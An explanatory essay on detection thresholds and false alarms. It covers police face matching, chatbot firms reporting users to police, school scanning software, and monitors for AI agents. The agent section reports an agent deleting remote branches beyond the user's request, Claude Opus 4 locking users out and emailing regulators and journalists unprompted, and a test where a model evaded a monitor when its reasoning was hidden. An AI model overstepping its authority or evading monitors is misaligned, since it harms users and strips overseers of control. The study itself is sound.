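Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that does not depend on any threshold. Let x be the average score of harmless people and y the average score of dangerous people, with scores stated as probabilities. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate, so

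(1 − b)x + by = b, and therefore x/(1 − y) = b/(1 − b).

If x and y are the same in two groups, the left-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is a perfect score, with x = 0 and y = 1. Even coming close to meeting all three conditions (calibration, equal x and equal y) requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

The theorem does not explain every gap between groups. It has no bearing on the Police National Database results, because none of the people searched for had a picture in the database. The software was worse at telling some faces apart. Modest differences in base rates also cannot explain very large ratios between false-alarm rates when danger is rare. If two people in 100,000 are dangerous in one group and one in 100,000 in another, equal hit rates and equal precision require false-alarm rates that differ by a factor of two,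 not seven or a hundred.

### What recorded base rates measure

The Broward County figures include only new offences that reached the police and the courts. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two groups commit an offence, but police record half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The recorded base rates are then 10% and 5%. A score trained on these records will rate the first group as twice as risky, and checking its calibration against the same records will not reveal the error. If officers then watch that group more closely because of its scores, the next records will seem to confirm the scores.

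In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated predictive policing of drug crime in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded drug offences clustered in a few poorer, mostly non-white areas. The simulated program used the police records and sent officers back to those areas.

Selection can also begin before any software runs. Bot Mutiny reports that 24% of the people South Wales Police officers chose for face scans in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the population.

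How much policing distorts recorded base rates depends on the offence. Police learn of most killings but of very few drug deals, so records of serious violence are probably a better guide to actual offending than records of all arrests. But nobody can tell from the records alone how much of a difference in base rates between groups is real. An operator who cites the impossibility theorem to defend unequal false-alarm rates may be relying on a difference that the police partly created.

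### Ways to set the threshold

A single threshold for everyone is easy to explain and requires no data on anyone's ethnicity or sex. But the same score can be weaker evidence that one person is dangerous than that another is. The table compares three thresholds for the higher-scoring group in the invented population, assuming that its dangerous members have the usual mean score of 3.

| | False alarms per million harmless people | Dangerous people flagged | Flags that are right |
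|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else, threshold 4 | 32 | 16% | 1 in 21 |
| The group, threshold 4 | 233 | 16% | 1 in 148 |
| The group, threshold 4.5 | 32 | 6.7% | 1 in 48 |
| The group, threshold 4.75 | 11 | 4.0% | 1 in 28 |

A threshold of 4.5 gives the group the same false-alarm rate as everyone else. At a threshold of 4.75, a group member who scores just enough to be flagged is as likely to be dangerous as someone outside the group who scores 4, as minimising expected cost requires. No threshold makes the group's figures match in all three columns, because the classifier's d′ is only 2.5 for its members. If the group's dangerous members also scored half a point higher, a threshold of 4.5 would make all three columns match.

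The cost rule therefore supports group-specific thresholds when the score overstates or understates a group's risk, but a single threshold when the score is already calibrated. Sam Corbett-Davies, Emma Pierson and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017) that equalising false-alarm rates with a calibrated score means detaining some lower-risk people in one group while releasing higher-risk people in another. Supporters of equal rates reply that harmless people should face the same risk of a false alarm whatever others in their group do, and that the score may have been calibrated against distorted records.

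Group-specific thresholds also face legal and practical obstacles. In 1991 the US Congress banned different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests, and in Britain a threshold based on ethnicity might well count as direct discrimination. The operator would have to decide which groups to use. In the laboratory's test at 0.80, the false-match rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A stricter threshold for all Black people would lose correct matches among the men to fix a problem that mainly affects the women.

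A higher threshold for everyone avoids these obstacles. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false-match rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2% and lowered the overall hit rate by less than two percentage points. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the hit rate was 99% for Asian men and 83% for Black men, so the disparity was now in missed matches. The test photographs were mostly clear, and a higher threshold would probably lose more hits with blurred pictures from security cameras. Police chiefs ordered a higher threshold in 2024 but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained of fewer leads.

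Better software can reduce both kinds of error at once. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* describes the laboratory's test of an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office has bought for a new national service. Over a range of thresholds, the algorithm had a hit rate of 100% and no false matches in any group. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) used the same collection of volunteers, of whom only 60 were Black women. The rule of three allows a false-match rate for that group of up to 5% if each woman counts as one independent case, or up to 0.5% if each of their roughly 600 searches does, and either would be an improvement on 9.9%.

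Replacing software takes time and money, and operators often put it off. Police were using an old version of Cognitec's software, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the company as saying that several later upgrades had significantly reduced bias. An operator that suspects a problem can also stop using its system until it knows more. Essex Police paused their live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

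## Flagging people from what they write to chatbots and online

Someone misidentified by a face-matching camera can usually prove who they are with a passport. A flagged chat is harder to resolve, because the user did write the words and the question is whether they will act on them. Chatbot companies now make that judgment, mostly from text alone, and sometimes pass the result to the police.

### From a flagged message to a police report

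According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), software scans ChatGPT users' messages and behaviour, trained staff review what it flags, and a small share of cases go on to investigators and then to the police.

| Who decides | Evidence they add | What they need to find | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Messages and account activity | Signs of a possible breach of the rules | Human review |
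| Reviewers | The rest of the conversation and the user's behaviour over time | A serious enough breach of the rules | A ban |
| Reviewers | The same | Signs of serious real-world harm | A deeper investigation |
| Investigators | More context, a structured risk assessment and, in difficult cases, advice from mental health and behavioural experts | An "imminent and credible" risk to others | A report to the police |

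OpenAI gives no figure for any of these thresholds. Someone who jokingly asks for help with a bombing may have broken the rules and can lose their account even if they aren't dangerous. Reporting a user to the police, however, involves a prediction that the user may hurt somebody.

Reviewers see more of the conversation than a classifier that reacts to a single message, so they should clear many of the novelists and people discussing the news that it flags. But their evidence is not independent of the classifier's, because both come from the same person's words, whereas the police can look for evidence outside the chat.

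In May 2026, police in Florida visited a woman after OpenAI reported her 25-year-old former boyfriend to the FBI. He had told ChatGPT that he would kill her before the end of the month. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account based on reporting by USA Today, says the police found that he had been pestering her since the break-up, later from a series of phone numbers generated by apps, and that she had kept screenshots. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. He received eight years' probation and no felony conviction on his record.

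The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) says OpenAI's report plausibly prevented harm. That may be right, but the man's guilty plea establishes only the stalking and the threats. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that the man had also told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but that his lawyer later said he owned no guns.

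The Florida officers received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A chatbot's replies may show that a user was writing a story with it or answering its questions, so police who don't have them know less about the conversation than the reviewer who reported it.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios of gun violence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Some saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended telling the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet their "higher threshold" for a report. They banned the account but did not contact the police.

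On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then drove to the local secondary school, where she killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 before killing herself. The Next Web reports 27 injured, while Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) puts the number at about 25. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

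Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI. She explained that, based on what the company could see in June 2025, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. It had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence might not discuss the target, means and timing, and it would report the same account under the new criteria. O'Leary dates the work with outside experts on these criteria to "several months" before the letter, so at least part of the change seems to have come before the killings. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the software's own thresholds.

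Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. The minister, Evan Solomon, said the company's commitments did not go far enough. The Next Web points out that these commitments are voluntary and that no Canadian law requires an AI company to report a threat it finds.

Requiring a target, a means and a time is a very strict test. If 60% of attackers who write about their plans mentioned each of these, and the mentions were independent, only 22% would mention all three. Dropping the requirement should catch more attackers but also lead to more reports of harmless people, which makes it a threshold shift. The behavioural experts might also improve discriminability, but OpenAI would have to follow up both reported and unreported users to find out.

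The killings show that the old threshold could miss a mass murderer whom the software had already flagged. The software and some of the reviewers raised the alarm, so the failure was the leaders' decision to set it aside. The number of other accounts that looked just as alarming in June 2025 is unknown. If there were nine others, all harmless, reporting all ten seems an easy choice. If there were 9,999, the police would have received 10,000 reports to reach one killer. Under the cost rule, even that could be worthwhile if each report led to a polite visit, but hardly if each led to an armed raid. The public learned of this account because of the killings, while banned users who went on to do nothing don't make the news.

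A report might not have prevented the attack either. In September 2017 someone alerted the FBI to a YouTube comment whose author said he was going to be a "professional school shooter". The FBI failed to identify him, and five months later he murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida.

Lawsuits may reveal other misses. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says staff reviewed the account the next day, including a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". She accuses the company of failing to warn the people named in his chats or to suspend his access.

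### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals. It also did not give the number of arrests and charges, the totals for earlier quarters, or the number of users and conversations behind the figure.

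If ChatGPT has a billion users, OpenAI reported about one in five million of them during the quarter, so the false-alarm rate of the whole procedure (the share of harmless users who were reported) cannot be much higher than that. Its precision (the share of reported users who were dangerous) could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that the referrals work. One concerned a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, and the other a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse the farmer of discussing over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt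 and objects that OpenAI handed over only the man's side of the conversation, as in the Florida stalking case.

OpenAI's regular statistics do not include a count of referrals over violence. For the first half of 2026, *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases. The child-safety reports are hundreds of times more frequent than the violence referrals. One likely reason is that an illegal image is itself the offence, so a reviewer who recognises it does not have to predict what the user will do.

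The company has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. Readers would also need to know what happened to the people it reported and to a sample of those it did not.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes a milder response that OpenAI announced at the same time. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening.

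### Threats to Anthropic and others

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also reported users, often for threats against the company. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine reports to the San Francisco police in 2026 about threats to Anthropic's staff. Five of the threats were made in conversations with Claude or customer support. In all five cases Anthropic identified the user to the police, even when its security staff doubted the threat.

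In June a man in Oklahoma who could not get a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee looked beyond the chat to his background, found a history of violent crime and judged the threat credible. The man later said that Anthropic had been right to report him. In July another user wrote that they were taking 20 pounds of explosive to the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon, and Claude replied with a suicide helpline. Anthropic told the police the next day. By then its analyst did not find the threat credible, because no attack had taken place.

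A third user wrote in August that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". He sent the message on a Friday, and Anthropic went to the police the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. Common Dreams criticises Anthropic because it told officers that the man was going to kill everyone at the company but didn't give them the transcripts, which would have let them judge for themselves.

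Anthropic has reported threats to other people as well. In September a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026), in *You are never truly anonymous*, reports that software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them because they were so severe, and deputies then arrested her at home. She later said she uses AI like a "diary". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, says the charge is a second-degree felony under a Florida law against written threats. The law punishes the threat itself, so a conviction would not show that she would have attacked anyone.

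Police near Seoul raided the home of a man in his forties on 2 December after a tip from the FBI, according to *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (New Vision, 2026). *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) adds that the man had disliked one of Claude's answers and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He told the officers he had been angry and was joking. They found no explosives, judged that he was not dangerous and closed the case on the spot. The raid came eight days after his message, which would have been too late if he had meant to act at once.

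When the threatened people are a company's own employees, missing a real threat harms the company, while most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the reported users. This probably lowers the company's threshold for reporting. In August the employee who spoke to the police was not worried for his own safety and mainly wanted the incident on record. Outsiders can't check what the threshold is. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose data when "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm, but Brinsa found no published account of who decides, how fast or by what standard.

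### Finding 1,000 attackers among a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and in one year 1,000 of them will try to kill somebody and write about it to the chatbot first. The 1,000 is a guess. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime puts the world's homicide rate at between five and six per 100,000 people a year, which suggests that a billion average people would commit about 50,000 killings, but most killers probably never mention their plans to a chatbot. Even among 170 American mass public shooters, only about half had told anyone beforehand, according to *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (Jillian Peterson and colleagues, 2021).

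If the software flags 900 of the 1,000, its precision depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless users flagged | Flags that are right | d′ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 1 in 11,000 | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 1,100 | 4.4 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 in 110 | 5.0 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 1 in 12 | 5.5 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | about 1 in 2 | 6.0 |

A classifier with a d′ of 3, like the one in the invented population, would flag about 43 million harmless users to catch the same 900 attackers.

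A large company could afford to review even ten million flags. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 830,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 460 people. But the reviewers would read the private conversations of ten million harmless users.

The next table follows the 0.1% row through the later stages, with guessed error rates for the people who make the decisions.

| | Harmless users | Attackers |
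|---|---|---|
| All users | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Software flags 0.1% of harmless users and 90% of attackers | 1,000,000 | 900 |
| Reviewers pass on 1% and 80% | 10,000 | 720 |
| Investigators report 10% and 70% | 1,000 | 504 |

About one in three reports is right, and nearly half of the attackers go unreported. The investigators have a higher false-alarm rate than the reviewers because the harmless users who reach them are the hardest to tell apart from attackers. Five in six reports would be right if the investigators wrongly reported 1% of these users, but only one in eleven would be right if they wrongly reported half.

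At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would make about 800 reports a year. Even if every report were correct, the reports would cover at most 80% of such attackers if ChatGPT had 1,000 of them among its users, and at most 8% if it had 10,000.

### Pupils' writing

The best public figures on how such alerts turn out come from American schools, many of which pay companies such as Gaggle to scan what pupils write in school accounts for signs of violence, self-harm, bullying or drug use. Gaggle's reviewers check what the software flags before they alert the school.

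The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months, according to an analysis of its records that the Associated Press published in August 2025. School officials judged almost two thirds of the alerts to be of no concern, including more than 200 from homework. The school called in students from one photography class over suspected nudity in their pictures, but their backup copies showed that the pictures were harmless.

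A precision of about one third is very high by the standards of the table above, probably in large part because of the base rate. Gaggle looks for unhappy and bullied teenagers, who are common, as well as for attackers. Nearly all its alerts about planned shootings could be wrong without changing the overall figure much. The Lawrence records also can't show how many pupils in trouble the software missed.

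The Associated Press also found that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the state's mental health law, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those pupils may have been in serious danger, but a hospital stay is weak evidence that an alert was right, because the alert helped cause it.

A false alarm can have serious consequences for a pupil. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl spent a night in a jail cell after Gaggle's software picked up an offensive joke in a school chat, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, which leaves little room for a lower threshold at which a teacher talks to the pupil instead. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the school had not used the product as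 intended and that he wished the school had treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

### The arguments over earlier referral

One argument for reporting users to the police earlier is that a banned user can open a new account, as Van Rootselaar did, or move to another chatbot, and the company may then lose track of someone it had reason to fear. Another is that reviewers can't search a house or question a former girlfriend. If they wait until the chat alone makes them confident, they may be waiting for evidence that only the police can collect.

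The word "imminent" could also have excluded Van Rootselaar's case, because she attacked eight months after OpenAI banned her account. On a strict reading, a danger that far away is not imminent, even if every reviewer had been sure that she would kill someone. Flexible criteria avoid this problem but lead to more reports about people who will never carry out their plans.

Civil libertarians object to private companies predicting crimes. Common Dreams compares the practice to the "pre-crime" policing in Philip K. Dick's *Minority Report*. The company chooses the threshold, no judge examines the evidence before the police receive a name, and the user may learn of the suspicion only when officers arrive. People who vent, joke or confide violent thoughts they would never act on are especially at risk of being wrongly flagged.

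Reporting may also make the classifier worse. Sheriff Carmine Marceno, whose deputies made the Florida arrest over the Claude chat, warned users that they are "never truly anonymous". Careful attackers who hear this can keep their plans out of their chats, which lowers the hit rate. People in distress may also stop writing to a chatbot that could have calmed them or directed them to help. Nobody has measured either effect, though the first seems likely because hiding a plan from a chatbot takes almost no effort.

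Some of this disagreement is about what the police do with a report. If they began with a phone call or a visit by a mental health worker who had read the whole conversation, a false alarm would do much less harm, and companies could justify reporting people on weaker evidence. But companies cannot control how the police respond. When the officers near Seoul visited the man who had lost his temper with Claude, they had a special operations unit on standby.

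## Monitoring AI agents and the people who direct them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and sending messages. Unlike a threat typed into a chatbot, an agent's actions can do damage as they happen, and one task may take hundreds of them.

A flag can concern the action, the agent or the person who directs it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident the company logged in which a user asked its programming agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on a remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. It would have been right to flag the command but not the user. One misread request is also weak evidence that the agent habitually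 exceeds its instructions.

Suppose each of the million people in the invented population directs an agent through 500 actions, and the ten dangerous people each direct theirs to take five harmful actions. Those 50 harmful actions are one in every ten million actions, while dangerous people hold one in every 100,000 accounts. If agents also cause harm by mistake in one action out of 10,000, that adds 50,000 harmful actions, spread over about 49,000 accounts. Even if a monitor flagged every harmful action and nothing else, only one flag in a thousand would lead to a dangerous person.

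### Checks that run before an agent acts

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran commands or changed files. In auto mode, a classifier, which is also a language model, makes most of these decisions instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Reading files and editing inside the project folder need no check. For other actions, a fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision.

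Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the hit rate on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. These two rates determine the d′ values.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.9 |
| Both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 |

The second stage raises d′ as well as shifting the threshold. It still lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage blocked. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

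With both stages, a dangerous action is about 210 times as likely to be blocked as a safe one. Half of all blocks would be right if one checked action in 210 were dangerous, but only 17% if it were one in 1,000 and 2% if it were one in 10,000. Anthropic does not give the base rate. The miss rate, measured at 17%, is also uncertain, since 52 cases give a 95% interval from about 8% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

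*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer without network access, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

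If all the dangerous actions are among those 720, the sandbox makes them about 14 times as common in the reviewed actions as in the full 10,000. That higher base rate improves precision without any change to the reviewing agent. But harmful actions inside the sandbox are never reviewed.

The reviewing agent denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, and 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. Those rates give a likelihood ratio of about 100 if every approved request was harmless. But a user's approval is weak evidence that a request was harmless. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command among the routine requests that each of 1,053 paid testers had to approve or block. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Some of the requests that OpenAI counts as wrongly denied may therefore have been dangerous.

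Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and a tester who blocked every request would have scored 100%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so letting either the testers or auto mode block a command would have raised the hit rate only to 89.6%.

An outside test produced far worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, which used 128 scenarios built on four tasks, including cancelling a job and restarting a service. The instructions varied in how specific they were. A second model labelled the agent's 253 actions, and people checked its labels.

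| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 27 | 115 |
| Harmless actions | 22 | 89 |

The hit rate was 19% and the false-alarm rate 20%, so d′ was about zero. Precision was 55%, but 56% of all the actions were dangerous, so blocking actions at random would have done as well. About 50 of the dangerous actions never reached the classifier, presumably because they were edits inside the project folder. The experiment concentrated on doubtful cases, so its error rates are probably higher than those in ordinary work. But consent is hardest to judge in these cases, and most of Anthropic's own misses were of this kind.

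### How false alarms add up over a run

If a monitor wrongly flags a share p of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a run of 500 harmless actions has about a 39% chance of setting off at least one.

| False-alarm rate per action | 50 actions | 500 actions | 5,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
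| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.4% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% over 500 actions, the monitor could wrongly flag only one action in 50,000. Always-on agents have no natural end to a run. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes such agents, with a separate check before they act. If one took 500 actions a day and the check had a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within a week would be 97%.

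Real errors are seldom independent. Suppose each run has 500 actions, and 1% of runs involve unusual but harmless work, such as testing a company's own security. If the monitor flags a tenth of the actions in those runs and none in the others, the average false-alarm rate is 0.1% per action. Independent errors at that rate would produce at least one false alarm in 39% of runs. Here only 1% of runs have any, but each of those has about 50. The expected number of false alarms per run is 0.5 in both cases.

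Misses can cluster too. If auto mode's classifier mistakes a user's remark for permission when an agent first tries a forbidden action, it will probably make the same mistake on the second and third attempts. All three attempts would then probably get through more often than the 0.5% of cases expected if each had an independent 17% chance.

Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a block. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include a block even if no action were dangerous. If Gusto's sessions are longer than that, either its false-alarm rate is below 0.4% or the blocks cluster in the same sessions. The 10% figure doesn't show how many blocks were correct, though Anthropic takes it as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work".

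Claude Code reduces the disruption from each mistaken block by letting the agent try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. If false alarms were independent and affected 0.4% of harmless actions, three in a row would occur in only about one in 30,000 runs of 500 harmless actions. When a session does reach the limit, a more likely explanation than chance is that the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous or the classifier keeps misjudging one harmless task.

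### Scoring sessions and accounts

An operator can use the same action flags to decide which accounts to investigate. Suppose each account in the invented population has 500 actions, and the monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions that dangerous people order and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. This example ignores the agents' own mistakes.

| Flagged actions needed to flag the account | Harmless accounts flagged | Dangerous accounts flagged, of ten | Account flags that are right |
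|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 394,000 | 10 | 1 in 39,000 |
| 3 | 14,300 | 9.6 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 4 | 1,700 | 8.2 | 1 in 210 |
| 5 | 170 | 5.1 | 1 in 34 |

Counting flagged actions helps because five harmful actions leave more evidence than one, but the improvement depends on the errors being independent. If the false alarms all come from the 1% of accounts that do unusual work, a rule that requires five flagged actions marks the same 10,000 harmless accounts as a rule that requires one. The stricter rule misses more dangerous people without reducing false alarms, so precision falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000. An operator therefore needs to know how false alarms are spread across accounts as well as how many there are.

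Another method gives the whole transcript of a session a single score, which lets the operator set the false-alarm rate per session directly. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's pre-release tests, describes a monitor that flagged about 1% of harmless transcripts. The testers told the model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without arousing suspicion. It never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, but succeeded in 19% of attempts when the reasoning was hidden. A session score can also detect actions that look harmless individually but are harmful together, though it may come too late to prevent them.

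In August 2026, OpenAI began testing a detection system that works across several sessions, according to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Previews Privacy-Safe Enterprise Agent Monitoring*. The system keeps business customers' data from human reviewers. This protects privacy but makes false alarms harder to count, because OpenAI's staff can't read a flagged session to check whether the flag was right.

Anthropic had a model regrade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026, which provides some evidence of how precise session flags are. The model looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. If the pipeline existed only to find that kind of harm, about 94% or more of its flags would have been wrong,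 but it probably also looks for other things, including harm that users ask for. Anthropic cites the gap between the two percentages as evidence that auto mode prevents harm, but the pipeline may instead flag harmless auto-mode sessions more readily.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that check the company's internal agents before the human response. The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that work on a model's internal activity. A reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation follow. SecurityWeek reports that a high-priority alert immediately pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Doubtful alerts therefore lead to a pause, which makes sense under the cost rule if a pause wastes only some computing time and a miss could be serious.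 Banning a customer because staff could not disprove an alert within 30 minutes would be much harder to justify.

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published no hit rates or false-alarm rates for the misuse classifiers that lead to account bans, so outsiders cannot work out how often a ban is correct. A count of bans reversed on appeal would give a minimum number of false alarms, because some wrongly banned people never appeal.

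### Agents that report people

An AI agent can also flag the people who direct it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 often took drastic action in test scenarios where users were engaged in serious wrongdoing and the model had access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". It locked users out of systems, or emailed journalists and law enforcement about what it had found.

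In one test, the model worked as an assistant in a simulated drug company and found documents about a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events from the US Food and Drug Administration. Its instructions were to follow its conscience, even against routine procedures. It emailed the agency and copied in a news organisation before the user could intervene. Anthropic wrote that such reporting might be appropriate in principle but could go wrong if the agent had incomplete or misleading information. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* notes that older models did the same, but less readily.

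Anthropic also ran a classifier on 414 test conversations to find surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. These counts include actions other than reports to the authorities, and the classifier makes mistakes. If its false-alarm rate were 5%, it would wrongly flag about 20 harmless conversations per model.

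In later tests, reported in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Kushal Agrawal, Frank Xiao and colleagues put models from several developers into staged cases of misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. They rose when the instructions urged the agent to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. An instruction to act morally gives the agent no new evidence about the suspect, so the extra reports seem to come from a lower threshold for reporting.

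Staged misconduct can show how often an agent reports real wrongdoing. Measuring false alarms requires innocent cases that look suspicious, such as a fraud-training exercise or a draft that the company has already corrected. Suppose agents work through a million sets of company files, 100 of which contain serious fraud. If they report half of the frauds and 0.1% of the innocent cases, they will make 50 correct accusations and about 1,000 false ones. For half of the accusations to be correct, the agents would have to report only about one in 20,000 innocent cases.

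An agent usually has little information beyond the files and messages it receives, whereas an employee who suspects fraud may know the people involved, remember earlier disputes and be able to ask a colleague what a memo meant. The agent also can't easily tell whether a document is missing or forged. Copies of one model share errors, so if a common accounting template resembles fraud, they may accuse every company that uses the template.

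The harm done by a false report depends on who receives it. A regulator can investigate before naming anyone, while a journalist may publish the accusation. An agent that first asks the user or the company's compliance staff may get an innocent explanation within minutes, but if the suspicion is correct, asking can alert the people responsible. In the drug company test, the executives planned to destroy the original safety data, and a question from the agent could have prompted them to do it sooner.

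## What shoot or don't-shoot simulations show about human thresholds

When a flag sends armed police to a scene, an officer may have to judge within a second whether someone is holding a gun. Psychologists have studied that judgment since the early 2000s with a simple video game, which lets them measure a person's threshold the same way they would measure a classifier's.

### The shooter task

*The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002) introduced the game, which psychologists call the first-person shooter task. Three years earlier, New York police had fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed man who reached into his pocket when they ordered him not to move.

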